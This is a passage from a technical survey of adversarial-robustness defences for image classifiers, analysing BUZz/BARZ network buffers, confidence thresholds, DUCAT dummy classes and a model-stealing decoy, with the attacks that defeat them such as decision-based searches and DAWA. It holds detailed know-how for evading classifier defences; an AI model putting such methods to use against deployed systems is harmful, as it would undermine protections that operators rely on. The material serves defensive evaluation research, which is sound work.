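If both networks put the boundary at 0.2, there is no buffer, and the pair is as easy to fool as either network alone. This is a real risk because networks trained on the same images tend to draw similar boundaries. Images also have thousands of dimensions, so two boundaries may be far apart in one place and cross in another, leaving no buffer where they cross. The designers expect attackers to have trouble finding such thin places, but the method does not rule them out.

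The designers tried to separate the networks' boundaries by using different architectures. With VGG16 and ResNet56, two common image classifiers, attacks still fooled both networks in the same way on more than a third of the images. The designers therefore decided to change the input each network receives.

### The secret transformations

Network j first applies a fixed linear map to the image, then enlarges the result by an operation iⱼ:

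x → iⱼ( Aⱼx + bⱼ )

The defender chooses the matrix Aⱼ and the offset bⱼ at random, keeps them secret, and trains the network on clean images altered in this way. If Cⱼ is the trained network and η the attacker's perturbation, an attack on an image with true label y succeeds only if there is a single wrong class ŷ for which

Cⱼ( iⱼ( Aⱼ(x + η) + bⱼ ) ) = ŷ for every j

The attacker has to meet all of these conditions with a single perturbation η. The designers argue that this is hard because each network receives a different version of it, iⱼ(Aⱼη).

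This argument is weaker for photographs than for simple pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, the designers chose all the entries of A and b at random. On CIFAR-10, a random A lowered clean accuracy too much, even after retraining, so they left the image unmixed and only added a fixed pattern of offsets to about a third of the pixels.

Adding an offset to an image does not change the perturbation. Suppose a pixel value is 0.10, the attacker raises it by 0.03, and the network adds an offset of 0.40. The network receives 0.53 instead of 0.50, which is still a change of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, then, only the enlargement makes the perturbation differ between networks. The offsets may still help indirectly, since networks trained with different offset patterns may learn different boundaries.

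BUZz8 uses eight networks and eight image sizes, from the original 32 by 32 pixels to 104 by 104. BUZz4 uses four sizes, and BUZz2 uses only the smallest and the largest. The eight networks together process about 40 times as many pixels as one ordinary network, so answering a query probably takes about 40 times as much computation.

### A buffer from one network

Mahmood and colleagues also describe a version that uses a single unmodified network and needs much less computation. The network gives each class a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system returns the top class only if its score reaches a threshold θ. An image well inside a class scores close to 1, and the score falls as the image approaches a boundary, so the rejected images form a band between the classes.

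This needs no transformations and no retraining, but the designers point out that an attacker has an obvious response, which is to keep altering an image until a substitute model is highly confident in the wrong class and hope that the real network is too. A mixed version uses two transformed networks and applies a threshold to one of them.

### The measure δ

A system that rejects everything is never fooled, so a defence's success against attacks means little without its clean accuracy. The designers combine the two in a measure called δ. It uses these quantities:

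- p is the clean accuracy of an undefended network.
- γ is the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence, so the defended system has a clean accuracy of p − γ.
- α is the attack success rate among images that the defended system labels correctly before the attack.

An attack fails if the system returns either the correct label or ⊥. Under attack, the system therefore handles a share (p − γ)(1 − α) of all images correctly. The measure δ is the drop from p to this share:

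δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

On the right, γ is the loss that the defence causes even without an attack, and (p − γ)α is the further loss from successful attacks. A lower δ is better.

For BUZz2 on CIFAR-10, the undefended accuracy is 0.93, the defended accuracy is 0.85, and the defence stops 0.68 of the attacks. The defence therefore handles 0.85 × 0.68 = 0.58 of all images correctly under attack, and δ is 0.93 − 0.58 = 0.35. The paper reports 0.36, probably because of rounding.

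In the formula, a rejected clean image counts as an error because it lowers p − γ, while a rejected attacked image counts as a success for the defence. This suits a defender who only wants to avoid wrong labels, but δ does not measure any harm from attacks that make the system reject an image.

### The mixed black-box attack

To test BUZz, its designers strengthened an earlier substitute attack by Papernot and others, which had started from only 150 images on MNIST. Their version, the mixed black-box attack, gives the attacker the defender's entire training set and unlimited queries. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

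1. The attacker trains a substitute on all 50,000 training images, labelled with the defended system's answers.
2. For each image, the attacker uses the substitute's gradient to make a slightly altered copy, which doubles the collection.
3. The attacker submits the new images, adds the answers to the training data and trains the substitute again. Steps 2 and 3 run for several rounds.
4. The attacker runs six gradient attacks on the finished substitute and submits the results to the defended system.

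In *Besting the Black-Box*, the later journal version, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) report that a one-step attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded 24.7% of the time when the attacker started with a tiny fraction of the training data, and 66.6% of the time with all of it.

The designers also ran a "pure black-box" attack, in which the attacker trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence. In both attacks, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale of length 1. This is about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, where the customary limit is 8.

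### The first results on CIFAR-10

The table shows results under the most successful mixed attack for each system. This was usually MIM, a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's rounded figures, so δ may differ from the printed value by 0.01.

| System, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacks stopped | Handled correctly under attack | δ |
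|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 93% | 28% | 26% | 0.67 |
| One transformed network, no rejection | 90% | 44% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Two architectures, no transformations | 85% | 63% | 54% | 0.39 |
| BUZz2 | 85% | 68% | 58% | 0.35 |
| BUZz4 | 81% | 86% | 70% | 0.23 |
| BUZz8 | 76% | 93% | 71% | 0.22 |
| One network, threshold 0.95 | 85% | 77% | 65% | 0.28 |
| One network, threshold 0.99 | 79% | 89% | 70% | 0.23 |
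| Two transformed networks, one with threshold 0.70 | 82% | 80% | 66% | 0.27 |

Each additional network can cause the defence to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Going from four networks (BUZz4) to eight (BUZz8) lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points and raises the share of inputs handled correctly under attack by one point. If a needless rejection is as bad as a wrong answer, BUZz8 is better than BUZz4 only when more than about 80% of all inputs are attacks. BUZz8 is easier to justify when wrong answers are much worse than rejections, because it halves the attack success rate from 14% to 7%.

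Most of the gain in BUZz2 seems to come from comparing two networks, since the pair without transformations does almost as well. The designers tested each system on 1,000 images, so part of the five-point gap between the two systems could be chance. *Besting the Black-Box* reports a larger gap, with two transformed networks stopping 75.2% of attacks and the two architectures without transformations stopping 62.8%, so the transformations do appear to help.

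The single network with a threshold of 0.95 has the same clean accuracy as BUZz2 and stops more attacks, without secret transformations or a second network. On Fashion-MNIST, however, even a threshold of 0.99 stopped only 50% of attacks, while BUZz4 stopped 82% in the later tests at a similar clean accuracy. The advantage of several networks over a threshold therefore depends on the data, at least against this attack.

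BUZz helps little against attackers who want one particular wrong label. When the designers chose the target class at random, the undefended network already stopped 81% of the mixed attacks and so handled 75% of images correctly. BUZz8 stopped 97% but handled only 74% correctly because its clean accuracy was lower. The designers attribute this to the other classes, which act like a buffer because a perturbation aimed at one class often has to cross them.

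### Signs that the attack was weak

In Mahmood and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, the pure attack was stronger than the mixed one, although they state that it never is. BUZz8 stopped 93% of the best mixed attacks but only 90% of the best pure ones, and BUZz4 stopped 86% and 84% respectively. The strongest attack they tried on BUZz8 therefore succeeded 10% of the time, not the 7% they report in their conclusion.

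The difference is small, but querying for labels improved the attack by about ten points against the undefended network and not at all against BUZz4 and BUZz8. Either the defence's answers contain little that an attacker can use, or the attack made poor use of them.

The design of the substitute supports the second explanation. It has ten outputs, one for each real class and none for ⊥, so it cannot learn where the buffer lies. The copy that Carlini and Wagner used against the outlier class did include the extra class. The BUZz substitute is also small, with four convolutional layers, while the defended networks on CIFAR-10 are much deeper, and attacks transfer best between similar architectures.

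Some of the gradient attacks also seem poorly tuned for transfer. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled even the undefended CIFAR-10 network only 2% of the time. It searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute, so its images lie just across the substitute's decision boundary and often fail on another network. An attacker who wants transferable images would keep changing each image until the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence.

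### The test of nine defences

*Beware the Black-Box*, by Mahmood and colleagues, tested BUZz and eight other recent defences against pure and adaptive substitute attacks. The others included one that applies a random series of changes to each image, a group of networks trained to disagree on the losing classes, and a statistical detector called The Odds are Odd. The attackers used the same six gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the defences shared one network architecture wherever possible.

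The study also varied the attacker's share of the training data, using 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 1%. This is useful because defenders often can't know how much data an attacker has. A defence that works against an attacker with 1% of the data may do so because the attacker's substitute model is badly trained.

The study reports that most of the nine defences offered little protection, but it is not an independent test of BUZz because Mahmood, Nguyen and van Dijk co-wrote both papers. It also left out decision-based attacks, partly because, according to Mahmood and colleagues, they may perform poorly on systems with randomised outputs. That reason doesn't apply to BUZz, which always gives the same output for the same image.

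### Decision-based attacks on BARZ

The first BUZz paper had also excluded decision-based attacks, on the grounds that they need many queries and perform worse than transfer attacks. Its supplement conceded that an attacker with unlimited access who could scan the boundaries would achieve the best possible success rate.

*Besting the Black-Box* includes the missing tests. The paper renames the buffers "barrier zones" and the defence BARZ, but keeps the transformations and the unanimous vote. The decision-based attacks were HopSkipJump and RayS. HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, then uses the answers to nearby queries to decide where to move. RayS looks for a direction in which the boundary is close, and could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

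The defence also has a randomised version. BARZ-8R2 picks two of its eight networks at random for each query and requires them to agree, and BARZ-8R6 does the same with six. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The figures for decision-based attacks are derived from the δ values that Mahmood and colleagues report, and refer to the more successful of the two attacks.

| System, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Mixed attacks stopped | Decision-based attacks stopped | Handled correctly under decision-based attack |
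|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, threshold 0.99 | 78.8% | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| BARZ-2 | 85.1% | 75.2% | 0% | 0% |
| BARZ-4 | 81.1% | 88.3% | 16% | 13% |
| BARZ-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | 39% | 30% |
| BARZ-8R2 | 85.0% | 68.0% | 76% | 65% |
| BARZ-8R6 | 77.7% | 89.8% | 87% | 68% |
| Adversarial training | 75.2% | 76.7% | 52% | 39% |

The buffer mostly fails without randomisation. The best attack got past BARZ-2 on every image and past BARZ-8 on 61%. These attackers had no access to parameters, scores or training data, and used only the answers that the system gives any user. The substitute attacks had failed to find adversarial examples that existed within the budget.

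The result for BARZ-2 is also relevant to the luring defence, which can likewise reject images on which its two networks disagree. It shows that an attacker can defeat this kind of check with a search guided by which images are accepted or rejected. Luring's two networks are related differently, however, so an attack on them might need a different number of queries.

The measured success rate also depends on which decision-based attack is used. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, RayS never succeeded against BARZ-8, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 11% of images. Against BARZ-2, RayS succeeded on 39% and HopSkipJump on 90%. Testing with RayS alone would have made both systems look much safer. Buffers of eight networks resisted attack far better on these simpler images than on photographs.

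Adversarial training is a useful comparison because the adversarially trained network tested alongside BARZ-8 has almost the same clean accuracy. Under the strongest attack tried on each, it handles 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 30% for BARZ-8. It gives all of those images the correct label, whereas some of BARZ-8's successes are rejections, and it uses one network instead of eight.

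### What the random choice adds

The abstract of *Besting the Black-Box* claims a robust accuracy of more than 85% against all the black-box attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, only BARZ-8R6 reaches that figure. The figure also excludes images that the system gets wrong or rejects before any attack. With those images included, BARZ-8R6 handles 68% of all images correctly under the strongest attack.

The paper attributes the improvement against decision-based attacks to the randomness. HopSkipJump has to compare the answers to many similar images, and a random choice of networks can change the answer even when the image stays the same. This misleads the search about where the boundary lies. Two other randomised defences in the study also did well against decision-based attacks but poorly against the mixed attack. One, which randomly resizes and pads images, stopped 85% of decision-based attacks but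 only 26.2% of mixed attacks.

This makes the 87% figure hard to interpret as evidence of a wide buffer. Randomness can hide a thin buffer from the search without widening it. An attacker could respond by sending each image several times and using the most common answer, though this would require more queries. The paper's results do not show how many repetitions this would take.

The random choice of networks may even make the final step easier for an attacker who can resubmit an image. To fool BARZ-8, an image has to get the same wrong label from all eight networks. If it gets that label from only three, BARZ-8R2 has a 3 in 28 chance of choosing two of those three, so the image would pass after about nine attempts on average. Against BARZ-8R6, an image that fools six networks would pass once in 28 attempts on average. The reported success rate averages over the random choices and doesn't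 count repeated submissions, so it understates the risk wherever an attacker can try again.

### An attacker who copies the defence

The mixed attack trains one ordinary substitute, but an attacker who has read the paper knows the architectures, the image sizes and how the defender draws the offsets. They can train their own eight networks with new random offsets and look for a single perturbation that makes all eight predict the same wrong class with high confidence. Images that fool all eight would be much more likely to fool the original defence than images that fool one small network.

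Mahmood and colleagues considered an attack of this kind and dismissed it because there are too many possible transformations to train a network for each. However, the attacker may not need the same transformations as the defender. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the outlier class transferred well from a copy with different parameters and training images. Whether the same would happen with BUZz depends on how much the random offsets change what a network learns.

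The designers planned to examine a smaller set of representative transformations in future work. They wrote that the security of BUZz doesn't come from keeping the transformations private, and they expected attacks to remain difficult if the transformations became known. *Besting the Black-Box* still calls the transformations secret and repeats the argument that there are too many to copy. Neither paper reports a test in which the attacker knows the transformations, so a cautious defender would have to keep them secret.

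Attackers who have all the parameters are outside the scope of both papers. They could run gradient descent through every network, because the linear maps and the enlargement have usable gradients. They would look for an image that all eight networks give the same wrong label, just as orthogonal PGD looks for one that fools both a classifier and a detector.

The designers plot the labels around one CIFAR-10 image along the average of the networks' true gradients and one random direction. The rejected area, or buffer, grows as they add networks. They take this as evidence that any attack, including one that uses the networks' parameters, would need a large perturbation. But the plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space around one image, and an optimiser could look for a thin part of the buffer outside that slice. By Tramèr's reduction, a buffer that was wide in every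 direction would imply a robust classifier, which is a much stronger claim than these tests support.

### An attacker who wants rejections

Some attackers may only want the system to stop answering. Requiring unanimity makes this easier, because they need to fool only one of the networks. Adding networks improves protection against wrong labels but also gives these attackers more chances to force a rejection.

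The published results count correct labels and rejections together, so they do not show how often BUZz rejects attacked images. A rough estimate can be made from the single transformed network, which kept the correct label on 44% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. BUZz8 can return the correct label only when all eight of its networks do. If those networks are about as easy to fool, BUZz8 would keep the correct label on at most about 44% of attacked images. Since it stopped 93% of the attacks, it would have rejected at least about 49% of the attacked images. An attacker who aimed for rejections would probably cause more of them.

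## Dummy classes that receive adversarial examples, and the attack that avoids them

Rejecting an input prevents a wrong label but leaves the user without an answer. A dummy class is an extra output that attracts adversarial examples. The system converts this output back to the true class, so the user still gets an answer.

### Decoy training

An earlier design also uses extra training data but has no recovery step. IBM's *Detecting adversarial attacks through decoy training* (US patent 11,501,156, 2022) describes a system in which the defender makes decoy data from the regular training data and trains the network on both. The system then runs the network on each input and uses the output to decide whether the input is regular or decoy data.

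The inventors expect the network to overfit to the decoys, so that an attack that follows the gradient will move the input towards data resembling them. The network would then classify the adversarial example as decoy data, which would reveal the attack.

The patent's description warns against defences that fail once attackers learn their design. It compares the choice of decoys to a cryptographic key, because an attacker may know the whole design and still not know which decoys the defender used. IBM claims that the method therefore withstands white-box attacks.

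The comparison is doubtful because a good cipher doesn't reveal its key, however many messages an attacker reads, whereas decoys affect a network's parameters. Averaging the activations from ordinary attacks, as Carlini did with trapdoors, might work here too if decoys attract attacks as reliably as the inventors expect. An attacker with the parameters may not need to find the decoys, because they can search for an input that has a wrong label and an output typical of regular data, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the outlier class.

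### One dummy class for each real class

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes dummy-class adversarial training, or DUCAT. A model with K real classes gets 2K outputs, and each real class y has its own dummy class, y + K. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the dummy for class 4 is class 14. If class 14 scores highest, the system returns class 4.

On CIFAR-10, the defender trains the network with ordinary adversarial training until epoch 105 of 130, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. From then on, each training step works as follows:

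1. Run ten-step PGD on each image x to make an altered version x′.
2. Divide the label of x between the true class y and its dummy, which is called d here for short. Put most of it on y.
3. Put most or all of the label of x′ on d.
4. Compute the loss for both images and update the network.

With pᵢ for the probability that the network gives to output i, the loss for one image is

a · [ −β₁ · log p_y(x) − (1 − β₁) · log p_d(x) ] + (1 − a) · [ −β₂ · log p_d(x′) − (1 − β₂) · log p_y(x′) ]

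The constant a balances clean images against attacked ones, while β₁ and β₂ set how each label is split between the real class and its dummy class. Wang and colleagues use a = 0.5, β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 1. The target for a clean image of a cat is therefore 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and the target for an attacked image of a cat is 100% "dummy cat".

They divide each label between a real class and its dummy because undivided labels failed. When they assigned clean images entirely to the real classes and attacked images entirely to the dummies, the network did very well under the PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack, because it had learned to recognise the products of one attack. Dividing the label of a clean cat image teaches the network that "dummy cat" is the next best answer.

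The problem can return even with divided labels. Starting DUCAT at epoch 100 instead of 105 produced a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The argument for separate classes

Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to give x and x′ the same label. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too strict and lowers clean accuracy. As evidence, they cite four networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of adversarial training. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or none did, and up to 40% of the adversarial examples fooled all four.

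Another possible explanation for these shared failures is that all four networks had the same limits, because they used the same architecture, ResNet-18, and the same training images. Bartoldson and colleagues' larger network, trained on far more data, uses only the ordinary labels and classifies about 74% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore succeed on at least some of the images that all four networks misclassified.

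The mapping also restores the strict requirement that the system classify both x and x′ as "cat". From the outside, a DUCAT system is an ordinary classifier with K classes, whose score for "cat" is the higher of the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat". Internally, however, the network can represent the class as two separate regions instead of one that covers both kinds of image.

There is a theoretical reason why two regions might be easier to learn. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, proposed a similar method, called DBAT, two months before DUCAT. They use the VC dimension V, a measure of how complicated a family of boundaries is. If a network learns a separate boundary for each of K classes from n images, then with probability 1 − δ the error on new images exceeds the training error by at most

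c · √( (V + log(K/δ)) / n )

for every class, where c is a constant. Suppose each class is the union of two shapes that are half as complicated. Learning the shapes separately replaces V with V/2 and K with 2K. With V = 1,000, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, this lowers the bound by about 29%, because doubling the number of classes only affects the logarithm.

The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses how to alter images before seeing any data, which Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge is not entirely realistic. It gives a reason to expect better learning from the same number of images, but it does not cover an attacker who studies the trained network.

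### The reported gains

Wang and colleagues reported that DUCAT raised both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training labelled 82.92% of clean images correctly and 46.74% under AutoAttack at 8/255. DUCAT raised these figures to 88.81% and 58.61%. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, improved from 87.49% to 90.02% on clean images and from 50.96% to 58.77% under attack.

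On data sets with more classes, nearly all the gain in accuracy was on clean images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 70.71%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 25.02% to 25.20%. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by about 10 points and robust accuracy by 1.6.

DUCAT can also be added to other kinds of adversarial training. It helped least with TRADES, which penalises the network for changing its output under attack. On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by half a point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. Training took less than 20% longer in every case, since only the last layer of the network doubles in size.

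### What the attacker was allowed to know

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's parameters and can see that it has 2K outputs. They also assume that the attacker does not know the mapping from dummy classes to real ones, because the system applies it after the network runs. The defender can also shuffle the dummies, so that class 14 need not be paired with class 4. They argue that an attacker would then have to work out the pairs from queries.

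But an attacker who has the parameters should be able to work out the pairs from the network's outputs. DUCAT trains the network to assign a clean image of a cat about 75% probability for "cat" and 25% for "dummy cat", so the attacker can run a few ordinary pictures of cats through the network and see which output usually comes second. Repeating this for each class would recover the whole mapping without querying the deployed system, so keeping the mapping secret adds little protection once the parameters are known.

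DUCAT's designers tried to bypass the dummy classes by aiming PGD at a randomly chosen wrong real class. Accuracy was higher under this attack than under ordinary PGD, so they concluded that ordinary attacks were the greater danger. A comparison with networks without dummy classes suggests the opposite. Averaged over the four kinds of adversarial training, DUCAT's accuracy was 8 points higher than theirs under ordinary PGD (60.75% against 52.69%), but about the same when the attack aimed at a random real class (72.54% against 72.61%).

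Both of the later figures are high because choosing the target at random makes the attack weak. The attacker gets ten steps to reach one particular class, and fails if the only wrong class within reach is a different one. A more thorough attacker would try every wrong class in turn and succeed if any attempt worked.

### Where a standard attack stops

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why AutoAttack gives DUCAT too high a score. With zᵢ for the network's score for output i, a standard attack succeeds when some other output overtakes the true class:

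z_y − ( largest zᵢ for i ≠ y ) < 0

In a DUCAT system, the dummy d can meet this condition, but the mapping turns d back into y. The system makes a mistake only if another output overtakes both members of the pair:

max( z_y, z_d ) − ( largest zᵢ for i other than y and d ) < 0

The table shows the difference for a picture of a cat and a model with three real classes.

| Output | Clean image | Attack that lands in the dummy | Attack that avoids it |
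|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cat | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, dog | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, ship | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, dummy cat | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5, dummy dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6, dummy ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest output | cat | dummy cat | dog |
| Label after mapping | cat | cat | dog |

When the attack reaches the dummy class, the standard condition gives 4 − 7 = −3, which counts as a success under that condition. But the system subtracts 3 from output 4 and returns "cat", so the tester records a correct answer. The proper condition gives 7 − 3 = 4, which is far from misclassification. When the attack avoids the dummy class, the proper condition gives 4 − 5 = −1, and the system returns "dog". An attack that made "dummy dog" the highest output would also succeed, because the system maps that to "dog".

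An ordinary attack tends towards the dummy because it follows the gradient of the usual loss. A small rise in a wrong output's score increases this loss in proportion to the probability that the network already gives that output. In the clean image, "dummy cat" scores 3 points higher than "dog", which makes it e³, or about 20, times as probable. A small rise in the "dummy cat" score therefore increases the loss about 20 times as much as the same rise in the "dog" score. DUCAT creates this lead deliberately by giving a quarter of every clean label to the dummy.

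The same error can occur in attacks on any system whose final answer differs from the network's highest output. But an attacker who can only query the deployed system sees labels after the mapping, so a decision-based attack would never count "dummy cat" as a success. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report testing a decision-based attack.

### An earlier warning

Levi and Kontorovich had already pointed out that an untargeted attack may push an example toward the dummy class paired with its true class. This can undermine training as well as testing, because if every training attack ends in the paired dummy, the network isn't trained against attacks that reach other classes. They therefore aim each training attack at a random label outside the pair.

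They also measured how much the attacker's knowledge of the mapping matters. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their WideResNet-34-10 scored 50.31% when AutoAttack ignored the mapping, 47.82% against an attacker who knew that a mapping existed but not which one the defender used, and 40.08% when they included the actual mapping in the attacked model.

An ordinary adversarially trained network of the same architecture had a robust accuracy of 51.52%. Testing without the mapping would have made DBAT's robust accuracy seem about one point lower than that, when it was at least eleven points lower. But DBAT's clean accuracy was 95.01%, compared with 85.10% for the ordinary network and 95.43% for one trained without any defence.

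Wang and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that used dummy classes, DuRM, which adds one or two empty classes to help a network generalise. DuRM has no mapping, so they would not have learned of the problem from it.

### How DAWA avoids the dummy

DAWA changes the loss so that the attack works against the true class and its dummy together. It looks for the altered image that maximises

w · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − w) · ℓ(z, d)

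where ℓ(z, i) is the usual classification loss with i treated as the correct label. The weight w depends on which of the two scores is higher:

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_d) ) )

The constant c controls how sharply the attack switches between lowering the "cat" score and lowering the "dummy cat" score. If "cat" has the higher score, w is close to 1 and the attack mostly lowers the "cat" score. If "dummy cat" has the higher score, w is close to 0 and the attack mostly lowers that score instead.

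With c = 2, the clean image in the table gives w = 0.88. At the point where the ordinary attack stopped, "dummy cat" leads by 3 and w is 0.002, so DAWA works almost entirely on lowering the dummy's score, which an ordinary attack would keep raising if it continued. As the two scores become equal, DAWA lowers both and lets another class overtake them.

Yu and colleagues tested values of c from 0.1 to 100. At c = 100, w behaves almost exactly like a switch, so the attack targets only the higher of the two. The attack was strongest at moderate values, and on the main DUCAT network it peaked at about c = 2.

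DAWA also divides all the scores by the gap between the two highest before computing the loss, which reduces rounding errors in the gradient. The rest resembles PGD, except that before each step the attack checks whether an output outside the pair has the highest score, and stops early only if one does. It also keeps some of the previous step's direction and takes at most 100 steps, which get smaller as it goes on.

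A longer version with 1,000 steps combines this attack with others that each target a particular wrong class. These raise the scores of both the target class and its dummy.

A tester could also correct the objective without a new loss by adding the mapping to the network before running AutoAttack, as Levi and Kontorovich did. Nobody appears to have tried this on DUCAT, so it is unclear how much of DAWA's success comes from using the proper condition and how much from its loss.

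### The scores under DAWA

Yu and colleagues attacked three versions of DUCAT on two data sets. The first uses PGD adversarial training. The second uses MART, which treats misclassified training images separately. The third uses Consistency-AT, which encourages similar outputs for attacks on two variations of the same image.

The table compares their results with Wang and colleagues' scores for the same kinds of training without DUCAT. All figures are percentages for ResNet-18 at 8/255, and the last column gives scores under the longer DAWA attack.

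| Training | Clean, no DUCAT | AutoAttack, no DUCAT | Clean, DUCAT | AutoAttack, DUCAT | DAWA, DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.92 | 46.74 | 88.81 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93 | 46.70 | 80.65 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 83.42 | 47.72 | 89.51 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.56 | 25.02 | 70.71 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83 | 25.00 | 56.73 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
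| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 58.53 | 25.39 | 72.29 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

The score of the best reported version, which uses PGD training on CIFAR-10, falls from 58.61% to 29.52%. Most of that fall takes little computation. The 100-step attack lowers the score to 32.01%, and it gets below AutoAttack's result within three steps, while AutoAttack uses 4,900 steps.

Other standard attacks had the same weakness as AutoAttack. This network kept 62.71% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 73.03% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner had avoided the outlier class by targeting a chosen digit, but an untargeted attack has no chosen class to aim for.

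A chart early in the DAWA paper gives different figures for the version with PGD training on CIFAR-10. There, accuracy is 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the short DAWA attack and 26.42% under the long one. Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

At least part of the difference seems to come from using different trained networks. The clean, PGD and AutoAttack figures in their results table are identical to Wang and colleagues' averages over three training runs, so they were probably copied from there, while the chart may show one separately trained network. But this doesn't easily explain why the short attack did worse in the chart and the long one did better, so the attack's settings may have changed too.

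The table and the chart lead to much the same conclusion. The long attack lowers the AutoAttack score by 29 points in the table and 30 in the chart, and both results are far below the 46.74% of the same kind of network without dummy classes. The 29.52% figure is better to quote because it belongs to the full set of results and is less favourable to the attackers.

### A gain on clean images and a loss under attack

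In all six comparisons, DUCAT improves clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it gains 5.9 points on clean images and loses 17.2 under attack. With MART, it gains 2.7 points and loses 6.9. The loss is smaller relative to the gain on CIFAR-100, where both are about 14 points with PGD training.

The comparison uses AutoAttack for the networks without DUCAT and DAWA for those with it. This is reasonable because networks without DUCAT have no dummy class to divert AutoAttack. A stronger attack might lower their scores a little, but it would have to lower them by at least 7 points to reverse any of the six results, and by 17 to reverse the main one.

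If every mistake does equal harm, DUCAT with PGD training is the better choice on CIFAR-10 only when fewer than about 25% of inputs are attacks. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 49%.

Wang and colleagues' claim to have broken the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depended on AutoAttack's scores. They judged the trade-off partly by averaging the two accuracies. When DAWA's scores replace AutoAttack's, DUCAT lowers that average in five of the six comparisons and raises it only for Consistency-AT on CIFAR-100.

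Doubling the classes may still be a useful way to choose a balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Levi and Kontorovich varied the weight given to attacked images in training. With eight times the usual weight, their network scored 92.56% on clean images and 45.91% under AutoAttack with the mapping included. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it gained 7.5 points on clean images and lost 5.6 under attack, a much better trade-off than DUCAT's on the same data set. Their network is larger, though, and Yu and colleagues did not run DAWA on it, so the loss under attack may be greater than 5.6 points.

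Yu and colleagues also did not test several of DUCAT's reported gains, including those on Tiny-ImageNet, on WideResNet-28-10, with TRADES and at other budgets. The gain at 32/255, four times the usual budget, looks suspicious for the same reason as the main result. AutoAttack left 0.39% accuracy on the ordinary network and 6.74% with DUCAT. Wang and colleagues saw this as a sign that the defence generalises to stronger attacks, but the same pattern would appear if the adversarial examples kept landing in the paired dummy class.

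The May 2025 revision of the DUCAT paper predates DAWA by ten months, and DUCAT's designers do not appear to have published a reply.

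## Sending suspicious queries to a second model

In another group of designs, a detector sends ordinary queries to the protected model and suspicious ones to a decoy. The luring defence needs no detector because it sends every query through the decoy. A detector lets the defender leave most users' answers unchanged, but an attacker may get past it or notice which model answered, and it may send too many honest users' queries to the decoy.

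### Wrong answers for unfamiliar images

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) uses a decoy to prevent the theft of a classifier. The thief can query the classifier but has few images of the kind it was trained on, so they send whatever images they can get and train a substitute model on the answers. The KnockoffNets attack uses a different collection of photographs, such as CIFAR-100 images to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The JBDA attack starts from 150 images of the right kind and repeatedly alters them using the substitute's gradient.

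Both attacks produce queries unlike the training data, and the protected model is usually less confident about them. The detector therefore compares the model's highest class probability, y_max, with a threshold τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi widen the difference in confidence by also training the model to give every class the same probability on unrelated images.

They train the decoy, f̂, to be wrong. Its loss for an image x with true label y is

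−log( 1 − f̂_y(x) )

which is small when the decoy gives the true class a low probability. If f is the protected model, the system returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( ν · (y_max − τ) ) )

The constant ν controls how sharply the system moves from one model to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi set it to 1,000, which makes the blend almost a switch. With τ = 0.7, an image with a y_max of 0.71 has an α of about 0.00005, so the system returns almost exactly the protected model's output. At 0.69, α is about 0.99995, and the system returns almost exactly the decoy's output. Raising τ sends more of the thief's queries to the decoy, but also more queries from honest users.

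### The cost to the thief and to honest users

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence lowers the substitute's accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking example, on Flowers-17 (photographs of 17 kinds of flower), the substitute was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, a rival defence that alters every answer.

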